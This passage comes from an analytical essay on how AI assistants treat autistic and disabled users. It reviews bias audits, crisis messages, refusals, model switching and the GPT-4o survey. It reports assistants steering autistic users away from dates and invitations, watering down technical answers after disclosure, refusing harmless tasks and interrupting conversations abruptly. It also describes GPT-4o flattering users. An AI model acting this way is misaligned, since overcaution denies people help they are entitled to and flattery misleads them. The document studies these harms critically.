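A focus on features can still become overprotective if regulators treat any emotional conversation as a dangerous feature, since users can trust a chatbot without depending on it. In *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, which concerns children and adolescents, medical ethicist Theodoros Zarkos (2026) argues that regulators should target design choices that encourage dependence or make it hard to stop, and should not treat every emotionally meaningful exchange as harmful.

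Zarkos compared seven ways in which chatbots form relationships with young people against Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act, which covers chatbots that minors can use. Four, including emotional dependency and compulsive use, directly matched safeguards in the article, and two matched partly. The last, which combined trust, closeness and how authentic the companion seems, matched only indirectly because the article does not regulate these as outcomes in their own right. The comparison concerns the wording of a proposal, so it does not show that any of the safeguards work. Zarkos also found no long-term study that could show whether chatbots harm minors.

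His distinction should apply at least as strongly to adults, who do not need protection on account of their age. If an autistic adult talks to an assistant every evening because it is easier than talking to colleagues, that is not in itself a sign of harm. It would be more worrying if the assistant discouraged them from seeing friends, or if they wanted to stop but could not.

### If everyone is vulnerable, who comes first?

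Catalina Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht University, objects that if anyone can be vulnerable online, "nobody is vulnerable". In *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, on the Oxford Business Law Blog, she argues that children, people with addictions and people with low digital literacy will always need extra protection. She fears that attention to individual situations will displace measures designed for whole groups.

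Helberger and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that everyone can be vulnerable, but to different degrees. For example, some people are better than others at spotting a misleading interface. Luna's ranking goes further, because policymakers can use it to decide which problems to deal with first. Someone with debts, no family nearby and a history of psychosis could therefore get priority over someone who is merely tired, without either belonging to an official category.

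Fineman's version is more open to the objection. She acknowledges that people differ, but she wants to judge first whether institutions work for everyone, and to deal with distortions such as discrimination afterwards. Disabled people could reasonably fear a long wait before anyone addresses the discrimination they face.

Groups also matter for reasons that ranking doesn't address. Governments have a duty to consult disabled people's organisations, which presupposes that disabled people are a group. A company cannot find out whether its crisis messages misfire more often for autistic users unless some people in its tests have said they are autistic. These are good reasons to keep the category for research and representation, but not to treat an individual more cautiously because of it. *Shared decision making in mental health* warns that the people such a label covers may have quite different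 vulnerabilities, or none.

### Reading distress in private conversations

An assistant that responds to a user's situation, such as exhaustion or isolation, has to infer it from what the user writes, and it might also infer a disability that the user chose not to disclose. EU data protection law has stricter rules for health data, and these would probably cover such inferences. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) argues that protecting vulnerable groups under the Digital Fairness Act would have "real privacy costs". CIPL's corporate funders have an interest in fewer rules, but the concern is reasonable.

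In their theory of digital vulnerability, Helberger and colleagues argue that people become open to manipulation as soon as a company holds a profile of what persuades them, even if it never uses the profile. A record of when a user feels desperate could serve as such a profile. Michael Lines's lawyers allege something similar about his disclosures to ChatGPT.

The inferences may also be wrong. Goanta thinks predictions about people's susceptibility and future behaviour are too inaccurate to justify treating individuals differently in law. She adds that if a company's obligations depend on opaque assessments of each consumer, neither the company nor the consumer can know what the law requires.

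Rules about products avoid most of these problems. For example, the flattery classifiers that Steven Adler used did not have to estimate Brooks's state of mind, and a break reminder only has to track time. An assistant can also ask a direct question instead of guessing, and the company can delete any record of distress when the conversation ends.

But even with product rules, a company has to examine what users write to recognise a suicidal message, so crisis safeguards will always require some inference. A company that deletes everything may also miss a danger that builds up over several days. OpenAI uses temporary safety summaries to try to address this. If these summaries are justified, it is because suicide is irreversible, which doesn't justify keeping a record of who seems lonely or autistic.

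### Safeguards tuned to the majority

A safeguard that treats everyone the same can still suit some people much better than others. For example, a company might reduce flattery by training its assistant to express doubts politely, as in "You might want to get a second opinion on this." Many users will understand that the assistant thinks the idea is wrong, but someone who takes words literally may understand only that a second opinion is optional. A person who types slowly because of a motor impairment will get a two-hour reminder after far fewer messages than most users. Newman-Griffis and colleagues call this mistake assumed neurotypicality, and dropping the label "vulnerable user" makes it harder to notice.

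Defenders of universal safeguards can reply that the remedy is better design. The assistant could say plainly that the theory is wrong, which would be clearer for almost everyone. Companies could also let any user choose blunter wording or a different reminder without mentioning a diagnosis. I think this answers most of the objection, but only if the company recruits people who communicate in different ways to test its safeguards, since they are the most likely to notice that the polite version doesn't work.

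### Where the three positions part

Defenders of expert protection, disability studies critics and those who locate vulnerability in situations and products agree on much. They could all accept that an assistant should not endorse a delusion or exploit a disability. They differ on three points.

Defenders of expert protection think a label such as "bipolar disorder" can reveal a danger that a general test would miss, as when someone with that diagnosis suddenly becomes grandiose. Disability studies scholars object when outsiders use labels to override people, but they need the category of disabled people to claim rights and representation. Those who focus on situations and products think labels usually distract from the cause of the harm. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by comparing the quality of an assistant's advice with and without information about a user's diagnosis.

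The three views differ on how much safeguards burden the people they are meant to protect. On the expert view, an unwanted crisis message is a small burden compared with preventing a death. The disability studies critics think the burden is often greater than designers realise and keeps falling on the same people. On the third view, the burden depends on what the safeguard changes, so it is low for a limit on flattery and high for a lockout. Counting false alarms and asking the people who receive them how they were affected would narrow this disagreement, although people could still weigh the results differently.

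**Who may speak for whom.** Defenders of expert protection let clinicians and lawmakers speak for people who cannot currently judge their own interests. Disability studies scholars want disabled people to speak for themselves about their own lives, and through organisations that they lead. The third position, which locates vulnerability in situations and products, addresses this question least. The need for representatives is less obvious when a safeguard singles nobody out, but somebody still has to decide which features are harmful and how long a conversation can last before a reminder appears.

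## What assistants advise when a user says they are autistic

Several research teams have compared assistants' answers with and without information about a user's disability. They usually send the same question twice, adding a sentence such as "I am autistic" to one copy, and repeat this many times to separate the sentence's effect from chance. The results matter to autistic people deciding whether to mention their autism. Some disclose it hoping for advice that fits them better, while others don't because they expect stereotypes.

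Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 answers from six AI models and showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults. When users said they were autistic, the models gave more cautious advice, more often telling them to turn down invitations, stick with what they already liked, and stay home instead of going on a date. The 11 adults disagreed about whether this was good advice.

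### How the audit worked

The audit had six steps:

1. Wohn and colleagues drew up a list of 12 stereotypes from earlier research. In these stereotypes, autistic people have poor social skills or are introverted, difficult, dangerous, unintelligent, weird, obsessive, aromantic (uninterested in romance), unemotional, creative, honest or mean.
2. They wrote a dilemma for each stereotype in the form "Should I do A or B?" In the one for introversion, coworkers invite a tired user out for drinks, and the user asks whether to decline and rest or go and get to know the team.
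3. Each of the six models wrote 20 variations on each dilemma, which made 120 scenarios per stereotype.
4. The models answered every scenario for a user who claimed the stereotyped trait ("introverted", "shy") and for one who claimed the opposite. This was to check that the trait affected the advice.
5. The models answered the same scenarios for a user who said they were autistic, in one of five wordings, and for a user who didn't mention autism.
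6. Wohn and colleagues compared the shifts from steps 4 and 5, to see whether the models treated autistic users as if they had the trait.

Each model answered each scenario ten times under each of the four conditions, so every percentage below is based on about 1,200 answers.

Researchers in such studies can read a stereotype into almost any difference they find, a common weakness that Step 4 guards against. In 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, the advice changed significantly when the user claimed the trait. The dilemma about meanness mostly failed this check because only two models responded to the trait, so its results provide little evidence about that stereotype.

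### What changed

Wohn and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure with a ratio they call a gap:

gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| ÷ the larger of the two

The largest gap was in Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice about social invitations. It advised autistic users to decline in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3%), almost five times as often as it did other users (186 of 1,200, or 15.5%). Dividing the difference of 58.8 percentage points by 74.3 gives a gap of 0.79.

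The gap has an awkward property, which is that its size depends on which option one counts. If one counts the answers that said to accept the invitation (308 and 1,014), Claude's gap is 0.70. The choice can even reverse the order of the models. In the dilemma about whether to pick a favourite film or try a new one, DeepSeek-V3 has a gap of 0.73 for picking the favourite and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 0.33. For trying the new film, the same answers give DeepSeek 0.66 and Gemini 0.86. Percentages are therefore safer for comparing models. This table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each model recommended the cautious option, first without disclosure and then with it:

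| Model | Decline the invitation | Stick with a favourite | Skip the date | Let a slight go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |
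| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |

Across the six models, the share of answers advising the user to decline the invitation rose from 35% to 74%. Disclosure shifted the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Of those, 22 were in the four dilemmas in the table, where every change was significant except Gemini's on dates and GPT-4o-mini's on slights. The smallest shifts are less certain than the test results imply, because the test treats ten answers to one scenario as independent. The shifts on invitations and favourites are far too large for this to matter.

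Disclosure had little effect in other scenarios. When a user asked whether to give up on a hard problem at work or work it out alone, no model changed its advice significantly, so the models did not treat autistic users as less intelligent in this test. In the dilemma about a coworker's annoying habit, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini more often told autistic users to demand that the coworker stop. The advice seems to have favoured the user's comfort, which usually meant staying away but occasionally meant complaining.

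### Whether stereotypes explain it

The counts only partly support the idea that the models assume autistic people are introverted and advise them accordingly. The models advised users who said they were autistic to decline in 74% of answers, compared with 55% for users who said they were introverted, shy, timid, reserved or antisocial. Gemini advised both kinds of user to decline equally often, while the other five models gave that advice more often to users who said they were autistic.

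Wohn and colleagues also checked whether disclosure mattered most in the scenarios where the trait mattered most. They used a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlations ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. Some individual dilemmas had much higher correlations, such as 0.60 for Gemini on sticking with a favourite.

The results on confrontation fit the stereotype least well, though Wohn and colleagues count them as evidence that models associate autism with danger. Llama and DeepSeek more often recommended confronting a rude stranger when a user claimed to be dangerous or intimidating, and less often when the user disclosed autism. This advice looks more like an attempt to protect the autistic user than to protect the stranger.

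Wohn and colleagues suggest other explanations. Models may be flattering users by telling them what a stereotypical autistic person would like to hear, or treating autism as an illness that calls for rest. General misinformation may also contribute. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that language models endorsed myths about autism more often than people did. The models were good at rejecting well-known medical myths but worse on autistic people's social and emotional lives, the subject of most requests for personal advice.

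### What autistic adults thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 people aged 22 to 65 who lived in the United States and had formal diagnoses of autism. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Each participant saw three charts of results like those above, with a reason a model gave for its choice, and three pairs of full-length answers to the same question with and without disclosure.

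Some participants found the caution insulting. One said of the cautious answers, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. This participant complained that the model "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody" and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person".

Other participants welcomed the cautious advice. One preferred it to being "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", and another thought it might help them feel more confident in their own decisions. Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

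They also noticed changes in style. Several liked that the answers for autistic users were more specific and suggested concrete things to do, and some found the ordinary answers wordy and vague. But the answers for autistic users could also be cold, which prompted the remark about Spock in the paper's title.

Participants often judged a recommendation more kindly once they had read the model's reason for it. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending and was surprised to find it was about the autistic person's comfort. This is weaker evidence in the models' favour than it seems, because the models were instructed to give the decision first and the reason second, so a model may have produced its reason to justify a choice it had already made. A considerate explanation can also make a stereotyped recommendation harder to spot.

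Even so, most participants said they would disclose their autism if they asked an assistant for personal advice, and only one said they would not. One participant decided during the interview to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. Two of the harshest critics had never used an assistant, while several who welcomed the caution used one weekly or daily. With 11 people this may be a coincidence, but regular users may also have found ways to work around bad advice.

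### The safety-opportunity paradox

Wohn and colleagues call this disagreement the safety-opportunity paradox. The same cautious advice can feel supportive to someone who is close to burnout and discouraging to someone who wants more friends or a partner. If a user says only that they are autistic, the model has no way to distinguish between these cases.

An assistant can give autistic users different advice without being biased. People who disclose their autism usually want it to affect the answer, and an assistant that ignored it would seem to have missed the point. If a crowded bar after work exhausts autistic people more than others, advising more of them to go home could be right. As Wohn and colleagues write, "one user's bias is another user's personalization." Calling the difference bias requires a view of what the advice should have been, and the audit has no record of which choice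 would have been better for anyone.

Still, some of the shifts are easier to defend than others. Tiredness was part of the dilemma about drinks, and noise and crowds are difficult for many autistic people. The shift on dating is harder to defend. Wohn and colleagues cite research in which autistic people were about as interested in romance as everyone else but had fewer opportunities. An assistant that steers them away from dates would reduce those opportunities further.

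None of this advice is paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because the user remains free to go out. Ben-Moshe's broader definition, which also covers interference with decision-making, fits much better. The user gets one answer and has no way of knowing that it would probably have been different if they had not mentioned autism, so they cannot correct for the difference.

The harm would also build up slowly. Missing one evening with coworkers matters very little, but someone who asks every Friday whether to go and is usually told to rest could end up knowing nobody at work. Robert Perske's argument for the dignity of risk applies here with few complications, because a dull party or an awkward date is a very reasonable risk for an adult to take.

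The audit required the models to choose A or B, so they could not ask, as a friend probably would, whether the user normally enjoys these evenings once they get there. Wohn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and several participants found the forced choices unrealistic. The prompts also introduced autism with the words "I have the following attribute", which makes it sound important to the decision. A passing mention in a longer conversation might have less effect. The audit did not include an irrelevant attribute, such as being left-handed, for comparison.

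### Tests of newer models

The six models in the audit date from 2024 and early 2025, and several were small and cheap even then. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both.

Gupta and Buryi wrote 24 questions of four kinds: planning and starting tasks, technical explanations, emotional distress, and requests for help with seeming more "normal". They paired each question with four invented users, who had ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Each model then answered under three conditions:

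- with no information about the user,
- with a profile that gave the user's neurotype, traits and preferences, and
- with the profile and four instructions, which told the model to structure its answer clearly, break tasks into steps, acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and never advise the user to mask their traits.

Two models each answered 24 questions for four users under three conditions, for a total of 576 answers. The profile and instructions were in the system prompt, the background text a model receives before the conversation starts.

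The profile alone made the answers longer and added about one and a half headings to each. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to less than 0.5, which probably helps anyone who takes "you might want to get a second opinion" literally. The instructions added more headings and more detailed steps. The models also started using about one emoji per answer without being asked.

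However, the profile did almost nothing to stop the models from recommending masking. Two AI judges scored this from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more encouragement to mask:

| Model | No information | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The instructions reduced the scores by only 44% and 36%, even though one of them banned masking advice outright. Telling the models the user's neurotype changed how they wrote, but they needed explicit instructions on how to handle masking.

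Whether a lower score means better help is debatable. In one question, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Both models gave practical tips for behaving like other people in meetings when they had no profile or instructions, but with them, both rejected the goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Many autistic people would prefer the second answer, and Gupta and Buryi cite research that links masking to psychological distress. But an adult with a job interview tomorrow may have decided that an hour of masking is worth it, and withholding the tips from them would be hard paternalism on behalf of neurodiversity. Gupta and Buryi did not work with neurodivergent people on the instructions or have them rate the answers, so nobody knows which version the intended users would choose.

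The study also tried to measure infantilisation, the main complaint of the critics in the interviews, but its two judges disagreed too much for the measure to work. Their agreement was −0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gupta and Buryi still treat the low infantilisation scores as evidence against the view that models are broadly patronising, but scores this unreliable can't support that conclusion.

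Gupta and Buryi did not test advice about invitations, dates or confrontations, so their results do not show whether newer models have the same tendency to recommend staying home.

### Simpler answers to hard questions

Disclosure made no significant difference in the audit's dilemma about a hard problem at work, but a choice between A and B cannot show whether an explanation has been watered down. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) checked for this in full-length answers. They put 500 demanding questions from ten subjects to five open models (models that anyone can download), with and without 26 different disclosures. Some disclosures were a single sentence, such as "I am autistic." Others were implied by an earlier request for help, such as a question about the settings of a screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind users.

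In the main example, the user asks a model to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which finance professionals use to price options. Without a disclosure, the model derives it line by line. When the request follows a question about a screen reader, the model compares options to insurance, leaves out the equations and offers to go through the mathematics. Screen readers can handle properly formatted equations, so the user had given no reason to leave them out.

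Upadhyay and colleagues scored how much technical content the answers lost after disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average loss of 0.34. This number is probably too high, because most of its components count losses but ignore gains. Suppose that, by chance, one answer has 20% fewer equations than the answer it is compared with, and another has 20% more. The average change is zero, but this method would record an average loss of 10%. Comparing pairs of answers in which neither user disclosed anything would show how much of the 0.34 is due to chance.

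Other evidence suggests that some of the simplification is real. The reading level, which can go up as well as down, fell by almost one school grade. Human raters with relevant knowledge preferred the answer given without the disclosure in 82% of comparisons. Upadhyay and colleagues also found similar cases in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, but they tested these models only on questions that had already caused large losses in the open models. The problem can therefore occur in commercial assistants, but this test can't measure how often it does.

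When users disclosed autism, ADHD or another cognitive condition, assistants left out about as much technical content as they did for users who disclosed sensory or physical disabilities, but their tone became slightly more patronising. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a few of the users with cognitive conditions asked for literal instructions or small steps. That reason does not justify simplifying a physics explanation for a wheelchair user.

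### When the model blames the identity

If the autistic user who wrote "I can't do this any more" had begun the message with "I'm autistic", an assistant could have responded kindly but wrongly attributed the distress to being autistic when the problem was the job. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of mistake by adding a sentence such as "I'm disabled", "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm straight" to the beginning of social media posts about distress, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It also used "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" to check whether any personal detail would have the same effect.

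The models offered crisis resources about equally often whatever the identity, which suggests that disclosure doesn't always make assistants more guarded. (For AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that disclosing a mental health condition made several models refuse more harmless tasks.) The models' explanations of the person's distress did vary with identity. In the suicidal posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the distress on a marginalised identity in 4.6% of answers and on a majority identity in 0.5%, although the posts gave no reason to blame either. In one case a model replaced a writer's "financial worries" with "your immigration status".

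Goel and colleagues did not test autism, and the mistake was rare for most identities. The main exception was immigrants, for whom Gemini's rates were 14% and 34% in two sets of posts. The mistake almost disappeared when the researchers gave the models guidelines that a clinician had helped write. But the models then also mentioned people's identities much less, which would be a loss for anyone whose distress did come from discrimination.

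### Telling the assistant what you need

In all these studies the researchers decided what the user would disclose. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. Participants mostly disclosed "by need rather than by name". One blind participant tells the assistant to leave out unnecessary asterisks because a screen reader reads them aloud. Another participant asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never named the condition that makes them necessary. Participants named a diagnosis mainly when the question was medical or when they expected the name to save them a long explanation.

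Assistants often did not meet that expectation. One participant had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy, and it still suggested a walk when they felt unwell. An assistant warned another participant, who cannot stand, not to stand up too quickly. At other times an assistant brought up a detail too often. After one participant mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, the assistant ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have them loosen the bottle cap.

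An assistant can also be too tough. One participant with an anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs constructive feedback instead of criticism, and it replied, in effect, that they should learn to take criticism. Like the models in the autism audit, which pushed users towards comfort, ChatGPT put a general idea of what is good for people ahead of what the user wanted.

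Some of the autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed had also concluded that describing particular traits or needs is better than giving only the label. Gupta and Buryi's results are consistent with this, since explicit instructions changed the advice on masking and the profile did not. For the invitation to drinks, "I like these people, but loud places wear me out after an hour" is much more useful than "I am autistic." It gives the assistant a reason to suggest going for an hour or proposing somewhere quieter, rather than staying home.

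This leaves users to work out which details matter and how to put them into words. That is hardest for people who are exhausted or who have only recently learned that they are autistic. Other people usually help by asking questions. A participant with a spinal cord injury in the study by Taheri and colleagues said that they tell people about their disability when asked, but an assistant "doesn't ask questions about it. You just have to tell it."

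## What crisis messages, refusals and model switches cost users

An autistic user who gets poor advice from an assistant can ignore it or explain what they meant. Safeguards can be harder to contest, because the assistant may show a crisis message instead of an answer, refuse to continue or pass the conversation to a different model. Defenders of these measures usually consider the interruption minor compared with preventing a death. Some users say that interruptions cut them off from help when they most needed it. Evidence for both views is limited, and much of the evidence from users comes from people already angry with OpenAI.

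### Crisis messages

If the user who wrote "I can't do this any more" gets a crisis line's number below advice about the job, they lose a few seconds and may feel embarrassed. If they get the number instead of the advice, they have to explain that they aren't suicidal before getting any help, and someone who is exhausted may not bother.

Crisis messages may also put off people in real danger. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that companies use stock referrals and refusals largely to limit their own liability. A teenager who mentions distress for the first time may feel dismissed by a templated helpline message and not try again. Kaveladze and colleagues would prefer assistants to act like the teachers, religious leaders and other lay people whom suicide prevention programmes train to ask directly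 about the danger, stay in the conversation, and work out with the person whom they could realistically turn to. The article presents no new data, and several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which sells an assistant. It also suggests shielding developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines, which Microsoft would presumably welcome.

Many of the same researchers had earlier surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of them had never tried a helpline. About a third had chosen AI because they were afraid people would judge them, and about a third had no professional or friend available at the time. A phone number alone is little help to someone who is avoiding people. But the survey covered only people who had chosen AI, so it provides no evidence about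 people who saw a number and rang it.

Crisis resources can interfere with treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress, patients deliberately relive a traumatic memory, and calming them too early defeats the purpose. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models soothed the patient, offered false reassurance, or inserted crisis resources into an exercise that was going as planned. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, although all four were nearly perfect at acknowledging feelings. The test shows that a model can react to distress without accounting for why the person is distressed, but AI judges did the scoring and no real patients took part, so it does not show that anyone got worse.

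### When the user declines help

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 assistants from eight companies to test what happens after a user declines a referral (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Each conversation opened with a clinician-written statement. The statements ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The simulated user then declined every referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

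Every assistant recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they varied widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals out of ten, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94.

Assistants that kept repeating a referral did not necessarily ask about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject had changed. The four Claude models seldom repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Assistants that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage someone to rely on them instead of on people.

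Assistants rarely asked why a user had refused outside help. Of 8,818 replies that urged it, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the user. An autistic user, for example, might dread phone calls but be willing to text, and an assistant can't find that out by repeating the same advice ten times.

In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of an assistant, the newer one persisted less after a user refused a referral. They think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested which response best helps people seek care. Soft paternalism doesn't settle whether to persist. A suicidal person's refusal may not be voluntary, which is a reason to keep asking questions, but repeating the referral doesn't establish whether the refusal is voluntary. The study didn't cover anyone who was never suicidal, and it bypassed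 any extra safety layers that companies add to their apps.

### Abrupt refusals

A user who is refused loses both the help and the thread of the conversation. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) uses the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm caused when an assistant suddenly breaks off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without a transition, which counts as abandonment under professional ethics. Someone who has just confided in an attentive assistant may take "I can't continue this conversation" as a rejection, feel ashamed of having spoken, and be slower to ask anyone for help again.

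This is plausible, but Ni and Yang themselves call it a concept and a hypothesis. Their main illustration is a single post on the social network RedNote, whose writer had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. Showing whether the harm is common or lasts longer than an evening would require a study of people who received different kinds of refusal.

They propose a gentler refusal in stages. The assistant would

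- explain its limits before any sensitive subject comes up,
- acknowledge what the user is feeling,
- say in plain language that a safety rule applies,
- offer two to four things they could do next, and
- make clear that the limit is about how the assistant works, not about the user.

The last step seems particularly useful for people who are used to hearing that they have said the wrong thing. Some of the sample wording would suit autistic users less well. For example, "Let's slow down for a moment so we can stay with this safely" doesn't make clear what is about to happen. Someone who only wants a resignation letter would also have to read several soothing messages before learning whether they will get one. The assistant still refuses, so the proposal does not help users who think it should have answered.

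### Switching to another model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to move sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It explains that reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer, follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users had no way to turn off the switching. One user complained of "silent overrides" and wrote that adults "deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance".

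After a model switch, the conversation continues, but the next reply may differ in tone, length and directness. ChatGPT decided whether to switch separately for each message, so the familiar model could return a moment later. A person who relies on knowing how the assistant will respond may find this more upsetting than an open refusal, because they can't tell whether they caused the change.

Exams could leave Shiely Amaya, an autistic optometry assistant in Calgary, sobbing or shaking, according to a Forbes article reposted as QOSHE's *Some ChatGPT Users Say Swapping Out Models* (2025). She valued the manner of the older ChatGPT model, which invented a fairy called Luma to encourage her while she studied. She knew Luma wasn't real, and she passed with 87%. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm, she said the change "mirrors the way that society disregards and dismisses autistic people". She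 was objecting to a new generation of models rather than a switch in the middle of a conversation, but many who object to one also object to the other.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers on its cheapest paid plan to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It is unclear how this affected conversations about sensitive topics.

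### The GPT-4o survey

Much of the anger concerned GPT-4o, the model that had flattered Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o, which it restored for paying customers after an outcry. Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o to keep the model available.

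Two of them, Duchesne and Xu, carried out the most detailed survey of what disabled users lost in the changes. They published the first results of their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (2025) on 18 December 2025, addressed them to OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware, and added a follow-up in February 2026. They had 645 respondents after removing people who failed checks on their attention or their use of the models. Of the 549 current or former GPT-4o users, 359 (65%) reported a disability, illness or mental health condition.

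The survey asked 78 autistic respondents whether GPT-4o served as a "cognitive bridge", meaning its stable, predictable patterns helped them process information, regulate themselves and handle interactions. About half said it significantly improved their cognitive processing, and another 38% said they depended on it for this. Asked how it reduced the need to mask, 87% said they could communicate naturally without "translating", and 72% said it understood their literal or detailed way of writing.

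Another question asked the 421 people who still used GPT-4o whether worries about switching had made them avoid it at a difficult moment. Their answers were:

- 47% had lost necessary support at a critical moment,
- 33% had used it with hesitation,
- 11% had found an alternative, and
- 9% said this had not happened.

Among those with a condition, 55% said they had lost support, compared with 35% of the others. Of the 421 respondents, 77% had begun avoiding personal or difficult topics. If even a small fraction of ordinary users react this way, some people will start hiding their distress because of a safeguard meant to detect it.

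#### What it can and cannot show

Duchesne and Xu found respondents through #keep4o and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and advertised the survey as being about GPT-4o's impact or accessibility. People who disliked the switching, especially disabled people, were therefore much more likely to respond. The 47% can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users lost support, nor the 65% to estimate how many GPT-4o users are disabled. Duchesne and Xu say the results should not be generalised to average users. They also declare that they belong to the #keep4o community and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid.

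The only positive answers offered for the "cognitive bridge" question described a strong benefit, which Duchesne and Xu acknowledge may have inflated the result. Of the current users with conditions who had tried to replace GPT-4o, 95% said they had failed, but those who succeeded would often have stopped using it and so would not have been surveyed.

The figures on wellbeing are the least reliable. Respondents rated their lives out of ten for three periods: before GPT-4o, while they had stable access, and after August 2025. They rated the first two from memory. Those with conditions reported gaining 4.1 points and then losing 4.1, although they could still use GPT-4o for at least some of their conversations. Those without conditions reported gaining 3.0 points and then losing 3.8. The disruption may have been devastating, but I suspect a good deal of the reported change comes from people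 who were angry in December remembering the spring as better than it was.

Duchesne and Xu also compare GPT-4o with antidepressants. Among disabled respondents, reliance on GPT-4o accounted for 8.4% of the variation in how much they said their lives had improved, compared with the 2–3% that Duchesne and Xu calculate for antidepressants. But the antidepressant figure comes from trials that compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo, so the difference between the groups shows what the drug did. The survey shows only that people who said they relied on GPT-4o more also reported more improvement, which one would expect from loyal users whether or not the model caused the improvement.

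The survey shows that the burden exists and describes what it is like. About 200 people said they had gone without support they needed, and there is no reason to think most of them were lying. The survey also suggests that uncertainty caused part of the harm, since people stayed away because they feared a switch. Telling users when and why a switch happens might reduce some of this harm without weakening the safeguard.

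The follow-up survey asked disabled users who relied on GPT-4o what they would accept instead of being switched to another model. Of the 108 who answered, 94% would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use and 62% would accept unobtrusive safety pop-ups, but only 18% would accept referral to a human. Most would apparently accept a crisis message if they could keep the model. A waiver would also address the lack of consent that makes secret switching paternalistic, though Irwin would probably have signed one at the height of his delusion.

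### Why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and later confirmed the retirement in its release notes. Business and education customers could use the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

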